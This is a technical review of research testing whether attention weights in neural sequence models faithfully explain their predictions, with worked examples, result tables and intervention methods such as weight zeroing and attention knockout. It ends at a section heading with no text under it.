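# Testing whether attention weights explain what a sequence model does

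## What attention weights are and what they would have to explain

Attention is an operation in neural networks that read sequences such as sentences, clinical notes or lists of genes. It combines information from many positions in the sequence, in proportions called attention weights, which the network computes separately for each input. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Anyone with access to the model can use them to colour the input text, producing a heatmap in which a few words stand out. Many people read this heatmap as an explanation of why the model produced its output. Since 2019, researchers have tested that interpretation by comparing the weights with other measures of importance, changing the weights, deleting the highlighted words, or switching off whole parts of the network.

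Attention weights have been read as explanations since the introduction of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, presented it mainly as a faster and better translation system, but they mentioned interpretability as a side benefit because many of the attention patterns they inspected seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute the appeal of this interpretation to the form of the weights, which explicitly map tokens to other tokens in a way that resembles human reading, whereas the internal state of an older recurrent network is an opaque list of numbers. They add that the step from "the model gives this word a large weight" to "this word mattered for the decision" was seldom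 stated as an assumption.

### From tokens to a weighted average

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and an attention operation derives three further vectors from it by multiplying it with learned matrices. The query belongs to the position that is gathering information. The key belongs to a position that might supply some, and the value is what that position supplies. For a query q and the keys k_1 to k_n, the model first computes a match score for each position j, where d is the length of the key vectors:

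s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that the dot product of two long vectors tends to be large, which would push the next step into a region where training hardly moves the parameters. That next step is the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares of 1:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

These shares are the attention weights. The output of the operation is the average of the value vectors, weighted by them:

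o = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

Two features of the formula affect any interpretation of the weights. The weights sum to one, so a token can lose weight merely because another token's score went up. They are also computed only from queries and keys, so they determine how much of a token's value vector enters the average but don't depend on what that vector contains.

Take three tokens with match scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real value vectors are long (Vaswani and colleagues used 64 numbers in each), but let each value here be a single number: 1 for the first token, 1.5 for the second and −3 for the third. The output is then

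o = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 + 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.75

A heatmap of this computation shows the first token as dark, the second as paler and the third as nearly blank, but does not show the values 1, 1.5 and −3.

### One layer over a recurrent encoder, or hundreds of heads

The best-known tests, from 2019, used a much simpler model than a transformer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mostly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, at each position. A single attention layer on top scores every hidden state against a query, which in question answering represents the question. It then applies the softmax to the scores and averages the hidden states with the resulting weights. A last layer turns that average into a prediction. The model therefore uses the hidden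 states both to compute the scores and as the values it averages.

This setting is close to ideal for heatmaps because it has one weight per token, one heatmap per input, and only one small layer between the average and the prediction. However, the hidden state at the word "waste" summarises that word in its surroundings, and may carry information from any other word in the text. The weight applies to this summary, even though the heatmap colours only the word. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also ran a plain encoder that processes each word without looking at its neighbours, so that the weight at a position concerns that word alone.

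In a transformer, every position has its own query, and each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to its input. Because of that addition, information can also move up the network without passing through attention.

The encoder of the original transformer had 48 heads, 8 in each of 6 layers. BERT, a widely studied encoder, has 144. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model by current standards, has 672 query heads, 24 in each of its 28 layers, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). On a text of 100 tokens, where each position can look only at itself and earlier positions, each LLaMA head computes 5,050 weights and the whole model computes about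 3.4 million, compared with 100 for the BiLSTM.

A transformer therefore has no single attention score. Someone has to choose a head, average over heads, or combine layers by some formula, and perhaps also correct for the size of the value vectors. An attention signal is any importance score produced this way, and the results of testing one signal may not hold for another. They may also not hold for another kind of model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* points out that the studies behind the original dispute mostly concerned encoders that classify texts, and a model that writes text one token at a time is rather different.

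### What a heatmap may be taken to mean

Jain and Wallace open with a film review that their model classifies as negative with near certainty (an output of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive). The attention heatmap highlights the word "waste". The conclusion they describe as tempting, that this word is largely responsible for the output, can mean several things depending on how "responsible" is defined.

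Saying that a word explains a prediction may mean that the word was necessary, so that removing it changes the prediction. Or it may mean that the word was sufficient, so that keeping it preserves the prediction however the other words change. Neither claim implies the other. In a review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful", either word might be enough to make the prediction negative, in which case each is sufficient and neither is necessary. In "not bad", the word "not" is necessary for a favourable reading but insufficient on its own.

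*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity and sufficiency by how often a model's output flips. To measure a feature's necessity, one varies only that feature and counts the flips. To measure its sufficiency, one holds it fixed, varies all the others, and checks how much less often the output flips than when every feature can vary. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) applies both ideas to words, using hate-speech detection as its case. The reason given is that an ordinary importance score does not show whether it measures necessity or sufficiency.

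A third, still stronger reading is that the highlighted words give the only account of the output. Researchers test this claim by looking for quite different weights that lead to the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that if one heatmap points to "waste" and an equally effective one points to "was", the two words cannot both be responsible. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) answers that attention provides an explanation but need not provide the only one. Jain and Wallace had already allowed that a model might have several adequate grounds for one decision. The distinction matters because a heatmap can fail this third reading and still meet the sufficiency reading by marking a word that is enough to produce the output.

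A weight of 0.6 against 0.3 could mean that the first token matters twice as much, or only that it matters more. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the form of an explanation does not determine how to read it. One person can take a list of scores as a forecast of how far the output will move when each feature changes, another as a ranking, and a third as a way to select the top few features. They argue that the explanation's purpose has to decide between these readings. That seems right, and it is a problem for the literature on attention, where a study often tests one reading and announces a result about "explanation" in general.

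### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can also accept a heatmap as an explanation just because it looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

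Their illustration is an imaginary system that explains its outputs with heatmaps. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words and distrust the others, and they make better decisions as a result. The heatmaps are useful even though, by design, they contain no information about which words the model relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, meaning how much an explanation helps a user with a concrete goal, as a third property.

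Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing whether it is faithful. Anyone who could tell whether a heatmap matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap. Tests also should not rely on human labels of the "right" words, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should show the mistake. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a model's forecast of reoffending.

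They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short of the full model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. Users need to know how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs.

"Reflects the model's reasoning" is still too vague to measure, and the usual remedy is to ask what the explanation predicts about interventions, that is, deliberate changes to the input, the weights or an internal activation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a definition of this kind. They call an attribution (an assignment of scores to tokens or other parts) faithful only with respect to a given model, a given family of interventions and a given tolerance. It has to meet two conditions:

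- Agreement: the change in output that the scores predict differs from the change that one observes after the intervention by no more than the tolerance.
- Validity: the interventions belong to a family that training has prepared the model for. If a test replaces words with a mask, the model must have met masked text in training.

Suppose an attribution gives a word a score of 2.0, meaning that masking the word should lower the model's raw score for its answer by 2.0. If the observed drop is 1.8 and the tolerance is 0.5, the attribution agrees with that intervention. It may still fail badly for another intervention, such as a change to an internal activation, because under the definition agreement is judged separately for each intervention.

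Attention weights alone fit the agreement condition poorly, because a weight of 0.6 is a share of an average, not a prediction that the output will change by 0.6 of anything. Turning it into a prediction requires a rule that the model does not supply. Most tests therefore ask only whether tokens with larger weights also have larger effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, measures this looser standard by the correlation between scores and intervention effects. It measures the stricter one by the average gap between them, which makes sense only for scores intended to estimate the effect.

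The validity condition addresses a real problem. A classifier trained only on complete reviews may react to a review with a missing word because the text is strange, and the reaction is then weak evidence about the word itself. The condition also deserves some suspicion, because Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that trained its own language model by masking tokens. That model satisfies the condition for masking by design, and most competing models do not. Read strictly, the condition would rule out most tests on ordinary models. It seems more sensible to ask how far each test's inputs lie from the training data, and whether a comparison with equally strange random changes can separate the effect of the strangeness from the effect of the missing word.

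### Where one can intervene

Researchers have tested attention by making changes in four places, and these changes leave different amounts of the original computation intact.

| Place | What the researcher does | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Input token | Deletes, masks or replaces a word | The trained parameters; the model recomputes everything else |
| Attention weight | Sets weights to zero, shuffles them or substitutes others | The hidden states or value vectors that the layer averages |
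| Attention head | Silences a head or replaces its output | The other heads in that layer and all earlier layers |
| Training | Trains the model again with uniform weights, or with a loss that rewards different weights | The data and most of the architecture |

Deleting "waste" from the review removes the word's influence from every hidden state, and the model then computes new attention weights for the remaining text. Setting the weight of "waste" to zero removes only the hidden state at that position from the weighted sum, and neighbouring hidden states may still contain information about the word. Deleting a token can therefore change the output a lot even when setting its weight to zero barely changes it.

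Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that a trained component computes the attention weights and that the other layers learned to work with it, so weights substituted by hand may be ones that no version of the model would produce. Retraining avoids this problem but produces a different model, whose behavior is better evidence of what the architecture can learn from the data than of how the first model arrived at its output. Shanklin and colleagues exclude retraining tests from their comparison of faithfulness criteria for a related reason, since their scheme covers only a fixed model and its responses to changed inputs.

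Many studies compare attention weights with gradients, which belong with the first row of the table. A gradient measures how fast the output changes under a vanishingly small change to the input. A deletion is a large change, so its effect can differ from what the gradient would suggest when the model is far from linear.

Jain and Wallace used three measures to quantify the results of these tests, and later work on attention has often used the same three.

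- Total variation distance compares two output distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so a two-class prediction that moves from 0.9 to 0.7 has moved by 0.2. The maximum is 1.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of attention weights, a and b. With m as their average, it equals ½ KL(a, m) + ½ KL(b, m), where KL(a, m) is the sum of a_j ln(a_j / m_j) over all tokens. It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when the two sets put all their weight on different tokens.
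- Kendall's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same tokens. It is the share of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation; three tokens form only three pairs, so without ties it can take just four values: 1, ⅓, −⅓ and −1.

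## Comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores

The simplest way to check an attention heatmap is to score the same words by another method and see whether the two rankings match. Jain and Wallace did this with gradients and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing a single word from the input changes the model's output.

### How the comparison works

For every text in a test set, Jain and Wallace went through four steps.

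1. Run the model on the full text and record the attention weights and the output y.
2. For each position t, compute a gradient score |∂y/∂x_t|, where x_t is the input entry that marks which word stands there.
3. Remove each word in turn, run the whole model again, and record the total variation distance between the new output and the old one.
4. Compute Kendall's rank correlation between the attention weights and the gradient scores, and again between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores.

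In step 2, the authors chose to hold the attention weights fixed, although a small change to a word would normally change them too. Their gradient score measures how much the output would change if the word changed slightly while the model gave it the same weight as in the heatmap. Leave-one-out scores need no such choice, because the model recomputes its weights for the shortened text.

The three-token example from the previous section shows how gradient and leave-one-out scores can rank tokens differently. The weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the values 1, 1.5 and −3, and the output 0.75. If each value grows in proportion to its input entry, the gradient score is the weight times the value, ignoring the sign, which gives 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3. These scores have the same order as the attention weights, so the correlation is 1. Deleting the first token changes the other two weights to 0.75 and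 0.25 and lowers the output to 0.375, a change of about 0.38. Deleting the second token changes the output by 0.32, and deleting the third changes it by 0.42. The token with the least attention therefore has the largest effect. Only one of the three pairs keeps its order, so the correlation with attention is −⅓, even though the weights are exactly the proportions in which the layer mixed the values.

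### What Jain and Wallace found

They used seven two-class classification tasks (film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge summaries), four question-answering tasks, and one inference task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Average text length ranged from 8 to about 2,200 tokens. For each task, they trained a BiLSTM and what they call the averaging encoder, the plain encoder that reads each word without its neighbours.

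The table gives mean Kendall correlations with the attention weights for some of these datasets. Ranges cover classes that the authors reported separately.

| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
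| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI task 2 (questions on synthetic stories) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.40 means that the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. At 0.05 the share is 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Statistical significance is a poor guide to how closely the rankings agree. On CNN the correlation was significant for 99% of articles although it averaged only 0.20, because long articles have enough words for even a weak correlation to be detectable.

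The averaging encoder's 0.84 on bAbI task 2 is less informative than it looks, because the BiLSTM answered only 48% of those questions correctly and, according to the paper, the simpler encoders did markedly worse on question answering. The encoders performed about equally well on classification, so the contrast between them there is more informative.

### Why the encoder matters

Jain and Wallace suspect that attention weights match gradient and leave-one-out scores poorly because the BiLSTM's hidden states mix in neighbouring words. In "not bad", the model may put a large weight on the state at "bad" and almost none on the state at "not", even though deleting "not" changes the prediction.

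In the averaging encoder a word can reach the output only through its own term in the weighted sum, so some agreement follows from the arithmetic. With the weights held fixed, the gradient for word t has its attention weight a_t as a factor. Deleting the word moves the average o by

(a_t / (1 − a_t)) × (o − h_t)

where h_t is the state at the deleted position. A word with a tiny weight can hardly have a large effect by either measure, unless its state lies very far from the average. The high correlations for this encoder are thus partly built in. They do confirm that a heatmap is more informative when each position holds one word.

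Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, tested whether mixed hidden states also cause problems for other methods. They trained models with penalties that earlier researchers had designed to make attention more faithful. One penalty, tying, keeps each hidden state close to its own word's vector, and another, conicity, keeps the states from all pointing in the same direction. They then measured agreement among four attribution methods, none of which uses attention weights as scores. For a BiLSTM that classifies questions, the conicity penalty raised the methods' mean Kendall correlation from 0.37 to 0.77 with almost no loss in performance. The effect was uneven, and on another dataset the same penalty lowered agreement slightly. Still, if mixing words in the hidden states also disrupts gradient-based methods, we can't tell from a low correlation between attention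 and gradients which of the two is wrong.

### The comparison scores have faults of their own

Jain and Wallace state that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. They argue that consistently poor agreement with more than one reasonable measure should worry people who rely on attention heatmaps.

Leave-one-out scores measure only how necessary each word is to the prediction, so two words that can stand in for each other, like "awful" and "dreadful", may both score low even though together they decide the prediction. Consistent with this, Jukić and colleagues found that attribution methods agreed less on texts the model had learned easily than on ambiguous ones, with mean Pearson correlations of 0.28 and 0.48 respectively on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. They guess that easy texts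 contain so much evidence that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which leaves the methods little to measure.

Gradients can also mispredict the effect of a removal. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) ranked the 20 components of a small transformer by gradient and by the effect of removing them. The rankings had a Spearman correlation (another rank correlation from −1 to 1) of 0.72 on a reversal task but only 0.27 on sorting. The components were parts of the network rather than words, so the result applies only loosely to word-level scores. Researchers still use leave-one-out scores as the standard, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) treats them as ground truth for judging another attribution method.

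### Unimportant words dominate a rank correlation

Kendall's correlation counts every pair of words equally, even pairs whose relative ranking by attention doesn't matter to someone reading the heatmap. In a film review of 179 words, the IMDB average, 89% of the 15,931 pairs are of this kind, because both words lie outside the ten most attended.

Jukić and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two imaginary methods both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. They score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. The methods therefore order 15 of the 21 word pairs differently, and Kendall's correlation is −0.43 even though both score the same word highest. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks, is 0.99.

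They recommend Pearson for this reason and because it was higher throughout their experiments. The second reason is weak because the two measures use different scales. For normally distributed scores, Kendall's correlation equals (2/π) arcsin r, where r is Pearson's, so a Pearson value of 0.65 corresponds to a Kendall value of about 0.45. On SST, the BiLSTM averaged 0.65 on Pearson and 0.50 on Kendall, roughly the gap that the difference in scale alone would produce. Pearson also has the opposite fault, because one dominant word can determine the result regardless of the others.

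The attention ranking is itself somewhat unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that 14.5% of adjacent token pairs switched order between fine-tuned variants of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and calls the finding preliminary.

Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection about noise and gave two replies. First, if unimportant words lowered attention's correlations with gradients and leave-one-out scores, they should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. But for the BiLSTM, those two measures correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The one exception was SNLI, in the leave-one-out comparison. Second, the same noise should also have affected the averaging encoder, but the correlation between its attention weights and leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher on average than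 the BiLSTM's.

These replies show that Kendall's correlation could detect agreement on such texts, but attention may still give the most weight to the right few words and order the rest arbitrarily. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a change in the input, so they may order minor words in a similar way that attention doesn't match. The authors leave this possibility open because it is unclear how many top words to compare and how to correlate two lists that contain different words. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared the top five features that different explanation methods chose for a model that predicts reoffending. The methods agreed somewhat more on which features to include than on their order, but they still disagreed widely.

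### Other attribution methods disagree too

The argument that gradients and leave-one-out scores agree better with each other than with attention did not hold for transformers. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with five newer methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT. The methods included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of a text, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a blank input to the real one. For DistilBERT, the paper used attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers into one score per token.

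| Mean Kendall correlation | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among the other methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the BiLSTM, attention is the outlier, as in the 2019 experiment. In DistilBERT, it agrees with the other methods slightly better than they agree with one another. Rejecting attention for its low correlation would therefore mean rejecting nearly all of the methods.

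Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate explanations. Jukić and colleagues hold that a single trained model has only one correct importance ranking, so disagreement means that at least one method is unfaithful. This argument overlooks that the methods measure different things. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement is informative only between methods that share, among other things, a baseline and a way of perturbing the input. Leave-one-out compares a text with the same text minus one word, Integrated Gradients compares it with a blank, and attention weights have no baseline. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients can therefore both be right and still rank the words differently.

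*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, shows heatmaps from several methods for one sentence. Nearly all highlight the word "technically", but the average Kendall correlation is 0.01. The paper advises practitioners to have people check whether explanations match human intuition. That would replace a doubtful test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against.

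Attention scores sometimes agree moderately with those from other methods. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, compared attention with methods including DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by their difference from a reference. On one dataset, attention and DeepLIFT were the most similar pair, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64.

### A newer comparison, and models without attention

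Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, made a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative language model. They averaged the attention each token received over all heads and all later positions. For the gradient measure, they calculated how strongly the model's outputs across the document respond to a small change in that token, this time letting the change affect the attention weights too. After controlling for position, they found a Spearman correlation of 0.53 between the two measures over 85 documents, and 0.64 when they also weighted attention by the size of what each head passes on from the token.

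Those figures are higher than the ones from 2019, but they are Spearman rather than Kendall correlations. For normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.53 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.37, close to the BiLSTM's result on film reviews. Because of the averaging, the test also measures a token's importance to a whole document, and a heatmap for one prediction could be much less accurate.

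The same team computed gradients for four Mamba models, which are language models without attention. These gradients correlated with the average attention profile of 67 other models at 0.42 to 0.47, almost as well as Qwen's own gradients at 0.50. Maiorca and colleagues call this evidence narrow because it relies on one reference transformer. But it suggests that much of the agreement comes from the text, because some words matter for predicting what follows, whatever the model. A positive correlation between a model's attention and its gradients would be more convincing if it were clearly higher than the correlation between that attention and another model's gradients on the same text.

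Weak agreement may also come from a poor choice of attention signal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a small model to predict, from attention weights, the effect of removing parts of a language model's source text. The small model performs about as well as a method that uses much more computation to carry out separate removals for every example. Attention weights can therefore contain information about the effects of removal that a plain average doesn't show. The small model still misses interactions between tokens, such as two words that can stand in for each other.

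### What a low correlation can show

A low correlation counts against one use of the heatmap, predicting which words would change the output most if altered or deleted one at a time. On the newsgroup posts, a reader who used the BiLSTM's attention to predict which of two words had the larger effect would do little better than guess.

Attention weights may influence the output even when they correlate poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. For example, the weight on "bad" may be essential to a BiLSTM's prediction because the hidden state at that position also carries information about "not", even if deleting "not" has a larger effect. A rank correlation cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model barely uses the weight. Distinguishing them requires changing the weight while keeping the hidden states fixed.

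## Zeroing attention weights in a trained model

To test whether a trained model depends on an attention weight, researchers can set that weight to zero and leave the hidden states unchanged. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this with text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, at about the time Jain and Wallace made their comparison. Serrano and Smith set a lower standard than Jain and Wallace did, because they required only that the weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance, whatever the encoder had already done to the words.

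### Taking one item out of the average

The test for a single item i has four steps.

1. Run the model on the whole text and store the value vectors, the attention weights and the output.
2. Set a_i to zero and divide each of the other weights by 1 − a_i, so that they sum to 1 again.
3. Average the stored value vectors with the new weights and run the layers that follow.
4. Compare the new output with the original one.

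Changing the match score s_i to minus infinity before the softmax has the same effect as step 2. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so item i drops out of the sum in the denominator, and every other weight becomes

a_j' = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all k except i) = a_j / (1 − a_i)

The second equality holds because the remaining exponentials are a fraction 1 − a_i of the original sum. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives the same result for masks that block many pairs of positions at once.

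Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights because the average would otherwise shrink towards zero. If an item with a weight of 0.9 is removed without rescaling, the remaining weights sum to 0.1. The classifier was not trained on such small vectors, so its output might tell us little about the removed item. After rescaling, the layer still outputs a weighted average of hidden states whose weights sum to 1, though perhaps in unusual proportions.

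### The removal formula

The items other than i contribute o − a_i v_i to the original average o. Dividing by 1 − a_i gives the new average, and subtracting o gives the change:

o' − o = a_i (o − v_i) / (1 − a_i)

The previous section gave this expression for deleting a word in the averaging encoder. In a BiLSTM, it applies to zeroing a weight but not to deleting a word, because deleting a word also changes the other hidden states.

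For the example with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an average of 0.75, the formula gives these results.

| Token removed | Weight | Value | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.429 | −0.321 |
| Third | 0.1 | −3 | 1.167 | +0.417 |

These changes match those in the previous section in size. The least attended token has the largest effect because its value is far from the average. Its factor a_i / (1 − a_i) in the formula is only 0.11, compared with 1.5 for the first token, but its value is 3.75 away from the average, compared with 0.25 for the first token's value. The effect of removing a token grows with both its weight and its value's distance from the average. Removing a token whose value equals the average would change nothing, at almost any weight.

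The change also equals a_i (m_i − v_i), where m_i is the rescaled average of the remaining items. Removing a large weight can therefore be harmless if the other items supply nearly the same vector.

The choice of rule also affects the result in this example. Without rescaling, the three changes would be −0.6, −0.45 and +0.3, and their order by size would match that of the attention weights.

The result also depends on how the effect of a removal is measured. Suppose that the last layer classifies a review as favourable whenever the average is positive. Removing any single token leaves the classification unchanged, and removing the third raises the average. Removing the first two together leaves −3 and reverses the classification. A test that counts changed classifications would assign the third token no importance, even though removing it moves the average more than any other single removal.

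### One weight at a time

Serrano and Smith tested two kinds of classifier, hierarchical attention networks and flat models. A hierarchical attention network has one attention layer that combines words into sentence vectors and a second that combines those into a document vector. Serrano and Smith changed weights only in the second layer. The flat models have a single attention layer over all the words. The classifiers assigned questions from Yahoo Answers to one of ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp.

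For each text, "Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) compared the effect of zeroing the highest attention weight with the effect of zeroing a random other weight. It first measured each effect by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's old and new outputs. Zeroing the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect, and most exceptions occurred where the two weights were almost equal. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4.

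They then counted how often the predicted class changed. These are the percentages of texts for the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, whose items are sentences.

| Dataset | Both removals flip the decision | Only the highest-weighted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 87.7 |

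In the remaining 1% to 3% of texts, only the random removal flipped the decision. When exactly one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was usually the removal of the sentence with more attention, by roughly three to one on Amazon and almost seven to one on Yahoo Answers. This is some evidence that the heatmap shows which sentences matter to the decision, though comparison with a random sentence is a weak test.

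In most texts, however, zeroing the weight on the most attended sentence did not change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is spread over the document. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough for the decision. They still find the result surprising for models that typically weigh ten sentences or fewer. If their explanation is right, the most attended sentence may often be sufficient for the decision but not necessary, and zeroing its weight tests only whether it is necessary.

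### Removing items until the decision flips

Because single removals so rarely changed the decision, Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order, rescaling each time, until it flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Ideally they would have compared it with the smallest set of items that flips the decision, but a review of 16 sentences, the IMDB average, already has 65,535 possible sets. They used three other rankings for comparison:

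- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest
- the product of that gradient and the attention weight.

Removing weights in attention order often took fewer removals to flip the model's decision than random order, but usually more than either gradient-based order. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

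The comparison is somewhat biased towards the gradient. A gradient has a sign and refers to the predicted class, so it ranks the items that support the decision first. An attention weight has no sign, so a sentence of praise in a two-star review might get a large weight even though removing it would make the two-star rating more secure. Serrano and Smith concede that attention might instead show which items push towards any class, but their test doesn't examine that.

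In the appendix results, removing the top item in the gradient order flipped the decision less often than removing the most attended item in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient's advantage therefore comes from texts that need several removals. Removing the top item in the product order flipped the decision more often than removing the most attended item in all 24 models, as one might expect, since the removal formula depends on both the weight and the value.

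If a text's class had not changed by the time only one item was left, Serrano and Smith removed that item too and fed the classifier a vector of zeros. They excluded texts whose class still did not change, as well as texts with only one item. The first exclusion is not random, because it affects only texts that the model had assigned to the class it gives the zero vector. Texts whose class changed only at this last step are also hard to interpret, because the final item alone had been enough for the decision, and the change came from an artificial input of the kind that rescaling was meant to avoid.

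### The encoder again

In many of the flat models with a recurrent encoder, the decision changed only after the weights on a large share of the items were zeroed, even though these models attend over as many as several hundred words. A heatmap with a few dark words is misleading for these models, because zeroing the weights on those words doesn't change the decision.

Decisions flipped after far fewer weights were zeroed when a convolutional encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. In the models without an encoder, zeroing weights in order of attention worked about as well as zeroing them in order of gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the decisive information over many hidden states, which agrees with the difference between encoders that Jain and Wallace had found. The models without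 an encoder had more reliable heatmaps but were modestly less accurate, by between 3 and 6 percentage points.

### Attention knockout in transformers

Decision flips are a poor measure for a model that writes text, because it chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens and almost any disturbance can change which one it picks. There are also far more weights to remove. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to this setting in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* and called it attention knockout. They chose a position that gathers information and one or more positions that supply it, and set the match scores between them to minus infinity in every head of several consecutive layers. The softmax then rescales the other weights automatically. They measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell instead of counting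 flips.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" zeroed attention weights to trace how two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The prediction comes from the last position, and only attention moves information between positions, so information about Beats Music from earlier positions must reach the last one through attention. For each model, the study took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly and zeroed attention weights between chosen positions, in windows of 9 layers for GPT-2 and 5 for GPT-J.

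Cutting the links from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last position lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Cutting the links from the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and these drops peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues infer that the last position first takes in the relation ("is owned by") and then uses it to retrieve the right fact about the subject.

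Some of the effect had little to do with the subject. Blocking attention to the first position of the prompt hurt the prediction whichever token stood there, a sign of what later work calls an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left that position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. The two peaks remained, so this check casts less doubt on the order of events than on the size of the effects. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) takes the same precaution, cutting all links except those to the first and current tokens so that the model keeps working under fairly normal conditions.

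### Cutting a link leaves other routes open

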